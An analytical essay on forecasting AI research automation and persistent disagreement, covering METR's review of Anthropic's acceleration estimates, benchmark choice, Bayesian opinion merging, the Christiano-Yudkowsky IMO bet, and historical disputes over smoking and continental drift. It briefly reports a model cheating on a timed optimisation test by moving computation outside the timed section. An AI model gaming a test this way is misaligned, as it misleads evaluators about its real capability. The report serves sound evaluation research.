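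Outsiders can't check that 80% figure, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Publishing it would help but probably wouldn't end the argument, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2^0.8 = 1.74). Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November, so the report surprised them and became the biggest single reason for their shorter timelines.

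This 1.7 is a much larger effect than Greenblatt's, because it applies to overall progress, while Greenblatt's applies to labour. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 1.7 speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.23, and a 1.7 speedup would require a labour uplift of about 3.7. If METR is right, the figure of 4 from Anthropic's staff looks more reasonable than it did in April, although the models had also improved by then. With the exponent of 0.25 implied by Anthropic's April estimate, a 1.7 speedup in progress would require a labour uplift of about 18. Either that exponent is too low, or uplift grew enormously within a few months, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

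### What Anthropic says

Anthropic's own statements differ slightly. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report in August described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

A twofold speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)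 found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. People can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed while nearly agreeing on the facts, since speed-ups of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same but fall on either side of two.

Suppose a company reports that AI does much of the work behind its new models, but that its progress is no faster than before. Both claims could be true if progress has also become harder. Someone who thinks coding was never the bottleneck would take the report as evidence for their view, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion would reply that the speed-up will come later.

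### Which tasks are in the test?

Like Anthropic's index, METR's time horizon depends on which tasks it includes. The horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. He sees this trend as one of the main signs that AI will soon do AI research by itself.

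Those horizons are for METR's own tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and two or three times shorter on tasks randomly chosen from AI companies' work. By those ratios, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the companies' ordinary work. On easily checked tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep trying until it passes them, so one bad decision seldom ruins the result.

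The estimated trend can also change with the tasks. METR revised its task set in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. It had previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months. Some of the difference probably comes from newer models rather than the new tasks.

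A capability index has a similar weakness. Anthropic's index uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model at the same time, so it can compare models that took different tests. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is which tests to include. Most of the tests were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them helped measure its ability.

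Suppose AI has been improving equally fast at checkable and open-ended work, and then its pace doubles on checkable work only. An index that weights each kind of work by its share of the tests will rise 1.8 times as fast as before if 80% of the tests are checkable, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% are. Two companies with identical progress could therefore report different accelerations, even if each company's index accurately summarizes its tests.

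Easily scored tests can also quickly become useless. On one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster, and a person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. In some attempts, which Anthropic excluded, the model cheated by moving the computation outside the timed section. Anthropic no longer treats these tests as evidence that its models fall short of good researchers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

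Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) suggests starting from the tasks that make up an AI researcher's job. O\*NET is a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations, which economists use to study automation. Epoch AI listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Existing tests leave out many of these tasks, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear standard of success. However, the ratings are subjective, and AI might improve itself in ways that don't resemble a human researcher's job.

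### Checkable and open-ended research

Two tests this year gave AI agents research problems that people had already solved but whose solutions the agents couldn't look up. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and unambiguously rejected both.

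The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

This is good evidence that those agents did poor research on those questions, but two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues include well-known sceptics of an intelligence explosion, and they recruited collaborators with other views partly for that reason. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early ideas. A commenter on the essay adds that budgeting time and deciding when to change course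 may depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. If so, better software could fix some of these failures quickly.

The other test, which Anthropic describes in its April system card, had a more favourable result. Outside testers gave models an unpublished machine learning task and counted how many of its five key insights each model rediscovered. Claude Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four. The testers had no direct measurement of how long people would need to find the same insights. A task with five known insights is also narrower than the question behind a whole paper, so the two tests don't contradict each other.

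Hardly anyone disputes these results, or that AI is much better at work that is easy to check than at work that isn't. The camps disagree about how much AI progress depends on work that is hard to check. Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI can automate most of the work without being creative. Greenblatt similarly thinks that engineers with ordinary judgement would speed up research a lot if they were very fast.

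Kirgis and colleagues expect rapid gains on narrow, checkable goals such as efficiency, but don't think these will lead to explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. If AI does half of research 100 times as fast and can't speed up the other half, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If AI does all but 5% of research 100 times as fast, the whole goes about 17 times as fast. Nobody has measured the share that AI can't speed up, and it could change as companies reorganise research around what AI does well.

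METR's main finding, that the pace doubled on well-specified tasks, is therefore what either camp might have predicted for 2026. It is weaker evidence for one camp over the other than the headlines suggest, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. METR's finding is still strong evidence against the view that AI would hardly speed up research.

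The camps also disagree about bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious one that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a reason to think that AI may be within a year of fully improving itself. Kirgis and colleagues, writing before METR's report, had argued that some bottlenecks go unrecognised until they start causing delays. For example, few people thought about electricity supply before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This is a fair point, but it applies equally at any speed of progress, so it isn't by itself a reason to expect a slowdown soon.

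### Which disagreements would survive agreed definitions?

If everyone used serial labour acceleration as the measure, much of the gap between 1.55 and 4 might disappear, and the rest would be fairly easy to investigate. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work, since people tend to overestimate their own gains. Greenblatt calls the level of uplift an unusually tractable crux, and he is not arguing about words, because he has said in advance what result would change his forecast. In April he said that confirmation of a true 4 would cut the expected wait for an automated coder from four years to about 1.3.

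Agreeing on definitions would not settle how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused, how much faster research goes when researchers speed up but the chip supply does not, or how much of research depends on judgement that AI lacks. People's answers to these questions also affect which measurements they trust. Someone who thinks judgement is the bottleneck has reason to prefer the two rejected papers to the index, while someone who thinks engineering is the bottleneck has reason for the opposite preference. Each will then find that the measurement they consider better supports what they already believed, which is a mild form of the experimenter's regress.

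## Can careful people see the same evidence and never agree?

People who trust different measurements might still come to agree if they saw enough evidence. A well-known theorem describes when this happens, but its conditions are strict, and careful people who don't meet them can end up disagreeing more.

### When opinions merge

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who start with different opinions can be certain that their predictions will converge, if they meet certain conditions. Both must see the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule, multiplying their odds by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. They must also agree on which events have zero probability, a condition called mutual absolute continuity. Convergence here means that the largest gap between their forecasts, over all questions about future data, shrinks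 towards zero.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, illustrates it with a biased coin. A sceptic gives the first flip an 11% chance of heads, and an optimist gives it 89%. After *k* heads in *n* flips, the sceptic's forecast for the next flip is (1 + *k*)/(9 + *n*) and the optimist's is (8 + *k*)/(9 + *n*). The gap is 7/(9 + *n*), however the coin lands. It is 78 percentage points at the start, 37 after ten flips, 6 after 100 and about 1 after 600. Agreement takes longer on harder questions, such as whether the long-run share of heads would be above 64%. In a simulation where about 64% of 600 flips came up heads, the two were still up to 23 points apart on such questions.

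Someone who is certain that the coin is fair will never join them. That person would still put the chance of heads at 50% after seeing 640,000 heads in a million flips. The condition about zero probabilities excludes such people, but Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that it demands more than avoiding dogmatism and that reason doesn't require it. When the possible outcomes form a continuum, everyone has to assign zero probability to some of them, and two sensible people may choose different ones. The condition also has little to do with how close two opinions are. One person at 99% and another at 1% can satisfy it, but one at 0.0001% and another at zero cannot.

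### The same news, opposite lessons

People only ever have finite data, which can move their opinions further apart even if they satisfy the condition. Nielsen and Stewart's example is an election between two parties with two possible candidates each. One pollster gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. The parties then choose their candidates. The more pessimistic pollster considers the first party's choice the weakest of the four and lowers the forecast to 33%. The more optimistic one considers the same person the strongest and raises the forecast to 67%. Neither has made a mistake. Their forecasts moved apart on the same news because they already disagreed about the candidates.

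Two people who see the same evidence move further apart whenever its likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person who already finds the hypothesis more probable and below 1 for the other. Repetition widens the gap much further. Suppose two people start at even odds on a theory, and one thinks a signal favours it by 2 to 1 while the other thinks the signal counts against it by 2 to 1. After ten such independent signals, the first person is at 1,024 to 1 for the theory and the second is at 1,024 to 1 against it.

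Two people can disagree about a theory even when they make the same predictions about the data. Suppose that each month a signal either appears or doesn't, and that both people start with even odds on the theory. One expects the signal in two-thirds of months if the theory is true and one-third if it is false, and the other expects the reverse. If the signal appears in 20 of the first 30 months, the first person will favor the theory by 1,024 to 1, and the second will reject it by the same odds. Yet their forecasts of the signal have matched from the start, and both now put the chance of it appearing next month at almost exactly two-thirds. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which guarantees agreement only about future data, not about what the data mean.

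*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that even a tiny amount of doubt about what a signal means can leave two people far apart in their beliefs after unlimited data, although each had been almost sure of learning the truth.

Here is a version of their example with numbers. An optimist gives a theory a 67% chance and a sceptic gives it 33%. The optimist expects a signal to appear about 70% of the time if the theory is true and 30% if it is false, while the sceptic expects about 75% and 25%. Each is 99% sure of these rates, to within a percentage point. The remaining 1% is for the possibility that the signal has nothing to do with the theory and could appear at any rate. The signal then appears 70% of the time:

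| Observations | With the signal | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 14 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 20,000 | 14,000 | 99.99% | 33% |

After 20 observations, both are almost certain that the theory is true, because such a small sample can't distinguish 70% from 75%. After 20,000, the sceptic can tell that the rate isn't 75%, concludes that the signal is uninformative and returns to 33% confidence in the theory.

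The sceptic's reaction is more reasonable than it sounds. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it to that of inspectors searching for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be very strong evidence of a programme, but if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

This kind of failure probably matters little for takeoff, because it needs a great deal of data. Acemoglu and colleagues found that people close to the ideal case agree for a long time before their views diverge. The failure also depends on how quickly the probability people give to surprising rates falls off. In the paper's main example, people still reach agreement if it falls off exponentially or faster, as in a normal curve, but not if it falls off much more slowly, as in a power law. Takeoff forecasters have few observations, so they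 are more like the two pollsters, who read a single piece of news in opposite ways.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Scientists can read the same result in opposite ways because a theory rarely predicts anything without additional assumptions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early 1900s that physicists always test a theory together with these assumptions. If the prediction fails, either the theory or an assumption is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people could keep any belief, whatever happened, if they changed enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

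Astronomers twice had to decide in the nineteenth century whether a failed prediction meant that Newton's theory was wrong or that one of their other assumptions was. The theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, then the most distant known planet. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory but gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune less than one degree from the position Le Verrier had predicted.

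Mercury's orbit also didn't fit Newton's theory. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun was moving slightly faster than the theory predicted, by about 41 arcseconds a century according to a later measurement, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing it, and others searched for decades, but it wasn't there. This time Newton's theory was wrong. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity gave a figure of 42.89 arcseconds, within the measurement's margin of error (Gillies 1995, *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*).

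Le Verrier had made the same move both times, and he couldn't have known from logic alone that it would work for Uranus and fail for Mercury. Duhem thought that scientists had to rely on "good sense" to decide when to stop rescuing a theory. His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who for years defended the particle theory of light by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions. Biot gave up after Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, though this wasn't logically required. But good sense is not very reliable. Duhem himself had written that even Newton's law of gravity was provisional, but in 1915 he angrily rejected Einstein's relativity as a product of the German mind.

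Some people conclude from such cases that politics or career interests must decide what scientists believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports Larry Laudan's objection that although someone can always rescue a theory, the rescue may be less reasonable than giving the theory up. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the general claim rests on a poor account of how evidence supports theories. Mercury's orbit supports their view, since astronomers did find out what was wrong, 56 years after Le Verrier's proposal.

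### Who reads what

Opinions can only merge if people see the same evidence, but researchers choose what to read. Nutrition scientists have argued for decades about whether cutting salt in everyone's diet would improve public health. In 2016 Ludovic Trinquart and colleagues examined 269 reports on the question, published between 1978 and 2014. About 54% supported the idea, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. A report was about 1.5 times as likely to cite another with a similar conclusion as one with a different conclusion.

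This bias is real but fairly mild. A report from the smaller camp would still cite the larger camp about as often as its own, because the larger camp has published more.

A mild bias in which studies people read can have a large effect, though, if they forget to allow for it, and the effect grows as they read more. Suppose a literature is evenly split, and each study favours its side by 2 to 1. Someone who starts at even odds and reads six studies in favour for every four against will be at 4 to 1, or 80%, after ten studies, and someone with the opposite habit will be at 20%. After a hundred studies each, the first will be at more than a million to one in favour, and the second at more than a million to one against.

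Reviews of the literature are supposed to prevent this by gathering all the relevant studies. Trinquart and colleagues found ten systematic reviews of the salt question, which together drew on 48 primary studies. If one review included a study, the chance that another did too was only 27%. The reviewers may have had good reasons for their choices, such as different standards for measuring how much salt people eat. But choosing which studies to include takes judgement, and the camps can disagree about that too.

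The takeoff camps seem less separate than this, since their leading members debate in public and sometimes work together. They mostly know each other's evidence, so their disagreement must come largely from how they interpret it.

### Four pictures of AI research automation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought several of these views together in July 2025. People from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society spent a day and a half discussing AI research automation. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. The report describes four possibilities:

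| Model | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier (explosion) | An ever larger share of research | A gain of perhaps 20% grows to 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold, and people drop out |
| Productivity multiplier (fizzle) | An ever larger share of research | Each improvement does too little to produce the next, and capabilities level off fairly early |
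| Amdahl's law | Some kinds of work, such as writing code and running experiments | The remaining work sets a manageable pace, and people stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Much existing work, while progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | It may be very fast, but people remain central |

All four models predict a similar beginning, in which AI does more and more of the coding and research speeds up somewhat. Seeing this happen is therefore weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Explosion and fizzle can look alike for even longer, because AI takes over more and more of the work in both. They differ in whether each improvement is enough to drive a larger one, that is, whether r is above 1.

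Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be difficult to use evidence to settle this disagreement in advance, because each group can use its assumptions to explain any contrary evidence as temporary. Their first example is that AI models of the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that the models would catch up quickly once that software improved.

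In the reverse example, someone expecting fast progress may point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do and argue that automating these will help automate the rest. Someone expecting slow progress may answer that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them only brings AI sooner to the tasks it can't do. If no bottleneck has appeared yet, that may be because there isn't one or because AI hasn't reached it.

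Jang, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, compares these replies to the two planets Le Verrier proposed, since both the replies and the planets protect a central theory by adjusting something around it. The comparison is good, but evidence still has some effect. Patel and the AI Futures Project both moved their forecasts substantially earlier during 2026, partly because of new evidence. Toner and colleagues also think better indicators of how far automation has gone are worth collecting, even if people will argue about what the indicators mean.

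### The search for a bet

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in late 2021, Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. They still had great trouble finding something to bet on.

One reason was that Yudkowsky and Christiano expected similar things in the short run. Yudkowsky described his view as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth progress until smooth growth ends the world. Both forecast the next few years by extending current trends, because they knew that this usually works best.

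They also cared about different things. Christiano was happy to forecast revenue, jobs or scores on any benchmark. Yudkowsky cared more about when AI would first do something new, and doubted that smooth graphs could show this. For example, a language model may get steadily better at predicting the next word without anyone knowing when it will be able to write a useful program. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that this would grow more like twofold than tenfold annually. Yudkowsky thought the use of machine translation could jump, but had no firm view about whether anyone could charge much for it, so they had nothing to bet on.

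This frustrated Christiano, with good reason. If both views predict the same events over five years, neither side should count those events as support afterwards. He suggested combining several smaller disagreements. If Yudkowsky gave each of five surprising events a 20% chance, Christiano gave each a 5% chance, and none of them happened, the result would favour Christiano by (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 to 1. Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to find anything that he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought 25% likely.

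They eventually found a smaller disagreement, over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be at all surprised by a run of shocking results in automated mathematics. Christiano at first gave an AI about a 1% chance of meeting the challenge by 2024, then raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He recorded the final predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. He gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

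In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced models that had solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions with no tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Yudkowsky had made the better forecast about the medal, though neither model solved the hardest problem.

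### What a factor of two can settle

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so the result favoured his judgement by 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67%, and someone who had given it 10% should now give it 18%. Moving from 10% to 90% would take seven independent results of the same strength.

If no AI had won gold, the result would have been even weaker evidence. Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who trusted them equally would have moved from 50% to 52% in Christiano's favour, and moving from 10% to 90% would have taken almost fifty such results. When both sides consider an event unlikely, a bet on it is informative mostly if the event happens.

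Even the factor of two applies to their forecasts of mathematical AI, which are only loosely connected to takeoff. A gradualist could reasonably have expected AI to do well in mathematics early on. If people who expect an abrupt takeoff would on average have given the medal a 13% chance, and people who expect a gradual one 11%, the medal would favour an abrupt takeoff by only about 1.2 to 1. That would raise someone's probability of an abrupt takeoff from 50% to 54%.

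The problems were also a poor test that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the models solved were rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from a similar American contest. Epoch AI concludes that the medal was mainly a sign of greater reliability, since the models had one attempt at each problem and left no logical gaps in the five they solved.

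Christiano had allowed for an easy set of problems beforehand, so it is not an after-the-fact excuse. He noted in 2022 that gold depended partly on luck with the problems. He also wrote that he would change his mind less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is very close to what happened.

Christiano expected the medal to matter more for predicting when powerful AI will arrive than for deciding whom to trust. He wrote that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That would also double the odds, but someone could make the same change and still expect takeoff to be gradual.

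### When is it fair to rescue a theory?

Christiano's allowance for easy problems was fair because he made it before he knew the result. Le Verrier's proposed planets were also fair, because they led to new predictions that could fail. He told astronomers where to look for Neptune, and they could search for Vulcan near the Sun, so Vulcan was a legitimate proposal even though it was wrong. Its defenders would have become evasive if they had kept claiming the planet was smaller and darker whenever a search failed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged scientific theories in roughly this way, by whether changes to them predicted anything new and whether some of those predictions came true.

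Many of the rescues in the takeoff debate could pass this test if people attached numbers to them. One such rescue is the claim that AI models used a mouse and keyboard badly only because of poor software. Someone who believed this might have put the chance of a large improvement within a year of better software at 80%, while someone who suspected a deeper limit might have put it at 30%. A large improvement would favour the software explanation by 2.7 to 1, and the lack of one would count against it by 3.5 to 1. In organised collaborations, opponents can make such forecasts before the results come in.

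The claim that AI has automated only easily checked work can also be tested, if its supporters say in advance which tasks are hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues did something close to this when they had experts judge research papers written by AI. If reviewers began to accept such papers, it would be evasive for a sceptic to then decide that research papers had been easy to check all along.

Gradualists who blame regulation for flat economic output should expect output to rise first in industries with few rules, such as software. A gradualist who names those industries and a date has made a new prediction, unlike one who mentions regulators only after output has stayed flat.

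Yudkowsky's view is the hardest to test, because it allows the world to look fairly normal until shortly before the decisive change. Christiano tried to derive a prediction from it in early 2023. He assumed that, if takeoff is fast, AI's annual revenue beforehand could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Once revenue reaches $1 billion, two of the six are ruled out. Gradualists expected revenue to get that far anyway, so the evidence favours their view by 3 to 2. At $100 billion, it favours their view by 3 to 1.

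Another researcher objected that Christiano had invented this prediction for the other side. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, decays. That doesn't mean every rate is equally likely under the law, or that measuring the rate weakens support for it. Similarly, a theory about how true AGI will work may imply nothing about the revenue of earlier systems.

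Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed does imply that earlier systems won't transform the world first. He seems right, so the view has to lose some support as those systems become more important. But his figures depend on where the range starts. The objector thought it had always been obvious that ordinary AI could earn more than $1 billion, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year. If the range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, reaching $1 billion is no evidence, and reaching $100 billion favours gradualists by only 2 to 1.

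Forecasts with dates are easier to judge. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance to a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 and another gives it 10%. If 2027 ends without one, the result favours the second person's forecast by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. The first person may reasonably move the date to 2029, but should have less confidence in the reasoning behind the original forecast. If that confidence stays the same however often the date moves, missed dates no longer test the forecast.

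## What settled the disputes that did end?

Most scientific disputes don't involve dated forecasts, so a missed date can't help settle them. Scientists have still resolved some of them on the evidence, or narrowed them a great deal, without the ideal experiment. For smoking, that experiment would have meant randomly assigning half of a group of thousands of teenagers to smoke for forty years.

### Smoking: how strong would the hidden cause have to be?

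By 1950, deaths from lung cancer had been rising for decades. Doll and Hill (1950) described two suspected causes: tobacco, and air pollution from cars, tarred roads, factories and coal fires. Cigarette smoking and some kinds of pollution had both increased over the previous fifty years, so the trend alone couldn't show which was responsible.

Most of the direct evidence pointed to tobacco. In a German study from 1939, only 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers. But studies like this start with people who are already ill, so the result depends on whom the researchers compare them with. Cohort studies avoid the problem by recording who smokes and then waiting to see who dies. Burney (1959), the US Surgeon General, summarised a cohort study of British doctors. The annual death rate from lung cancer per 100,000 people was about 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate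 smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. The risk fell after people gave up, and it fell most for those who had stopped at least ten years earlier.

The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed in 1958 that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. This could explain why lung cancer was more common in heavy smokers and less common in people who quit, since people with a stronger version of the gene might smoke more and people with a weaker version might find it easier to stop.

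Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied in 1959 by asking how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene raises the risk of lung cancer from *b* to *a*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, then:

smokers' risk / non-smokers' risk = (*b* + *p*₁(*a* − *b*)) / (*b* + *p*₀(*a* − *b*)) ≤ *p*₁/*p*₀

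The two sides are equal only if *b* is zero, which means nobody without the gene gets lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene had to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If half of all smokers carried it, no more than 5.6% of non-smokers could.

The gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If it raised the risk 20-fold and half of smokers carried it, fewer than 1% of non-smokers could carry it, making it 57 times as common among smokers. Nobody had found a gene that differed nearly that much between the two groups.

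Geneticists eventually found a gene of the kind Fisher had in mind. According to *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026), variants on chromosome 15 affect both how people smoke and, separately, their chance of lung cancer. But among people who smoke the same amount, two copies of the variant multiply the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7, which is far too little to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

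The same argument is much weaker for small effects. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes a later measure called the E-value, which is how strongly a hidden cause would have to be associated with both the habit and the disease to explain the whole effect. For a risk ratio of *RR*, it is *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)). A risk ratio of 9 gives an E-value of 17.5, but a risk ratio of 1.2 gives only 1.7, and hidden causes of that strength are common. Many of the effects nutrition scientists argue about are roughly this small.

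A big effect also has to stand out from chance. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) uses data on matched pairs of one smoker and one non-smoker. In 122 pairs, only one person died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. Suppose a hidden factor multiplied a person's odds of smoking by five, and the person who died always had it. Chance would then produce a result at least this lopsided about 3% of the time, or about 10% if the factor multiplied the odds by six. So even in this worst case, the hidden factor would need to be very strong to explain the result.

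According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the genetic theory failed in the 1950s mainly because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, and a population's genes don't change that fast. Cornfield's inequality, now the famous part of the story, may not be what convinced people. A study of identical twins in which only one smoked was a more direct test, but its results didn't come until 1996.

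This is an odd role for the trend, since Doll and Hill had considered trends no more than suggestive. The trend counted strongly against a gene acting alone, but it couldn't distinguish tobacco from exhaust fumes. Comparing smokers with non-smokers complemented it. Both groups breathed much the same air, so the comparison counted against fumes, though it couldn't exclude a gene.

Resolving the scientific dispute over smoking and lung cancer evidently didn't require everyone to agree. Little (1960), scientific director of a committee that the tobacco industry had set up, still called the link a theory in *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*. In *The Biology of Cancer* (1977), a letter defending his book of that name, P. R. J. Burch objected that recorded lung cancer deaths had risen at about the same time in men and women, although women took up smoking some 30 years later. The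 objection was reasonable, but Peto (1976) had already pointed out, in a review also called *The Biology of Cancer*, that better diagnosis exaggerated the increase. Better diagnosis would have raised the figures for both sexes together. As late as 2003, decades after the scientific dispute had ended, British American Tobacco maintained that science had not established how smoking might cause disease, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

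### Continental drift: a record on the sea floor

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and fossils of the same plants and land animals occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Opponents replied that the fit was a coincidence and that the animals had crossed on land bridges that had since sunk. They also objected that no known force could push a continent through the ocean floor.

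If land bridges were plausible, shared fossils were about as likely whether or not the continents had drifted, so finding more of them added little evidence for drift. According to Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory*, Keith Runcorn showed in 1956 that the magnetism of old rocks also supported drift. But many geologists doubted that rocks preserved a reliable magnetic record.

The evidence that changed most minds about continental drift came from the oceans. In the early 1960s Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms from lava at mid-ocean ridges and then moves outward on both sides. Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic anomalies over oceanic ridges*, saw how to test this idea. Lava becomes magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. If the field sometimes reverses and the sea floor spreads, the floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism, in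 a pattern that is mirrored on the two sides of a ridge.

The widths of the stripes provided a further test. Geologists could date past reversals from layers of lava on land. If the floor moves away from a ridge at 45 mm a year, a reversal 900,000 years ago should appear about 40 km out on each side, and older reversals proportionally further away. Nobody could adjust the dates to suit Hess's theory, because they came from different rocks.

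At first the prediction depended on another unproved idea, that the Earth's magnetic field reverses. In 1966, researchers identified a reversal about 900,000 years ago, and PBS's *A Science Odyssey* credits this with making sense of the pattern on the sea floor. Around the same time, the research ship *Eltanin* crossed the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctic plates. According to Malinverno, its magnetic readings were symmetrical out to nearly 500 km from the ridge, while earlier readings had shown symmetry to only about 100 km. Readings from voyages hundreds of kilometres apart had the same pattern.

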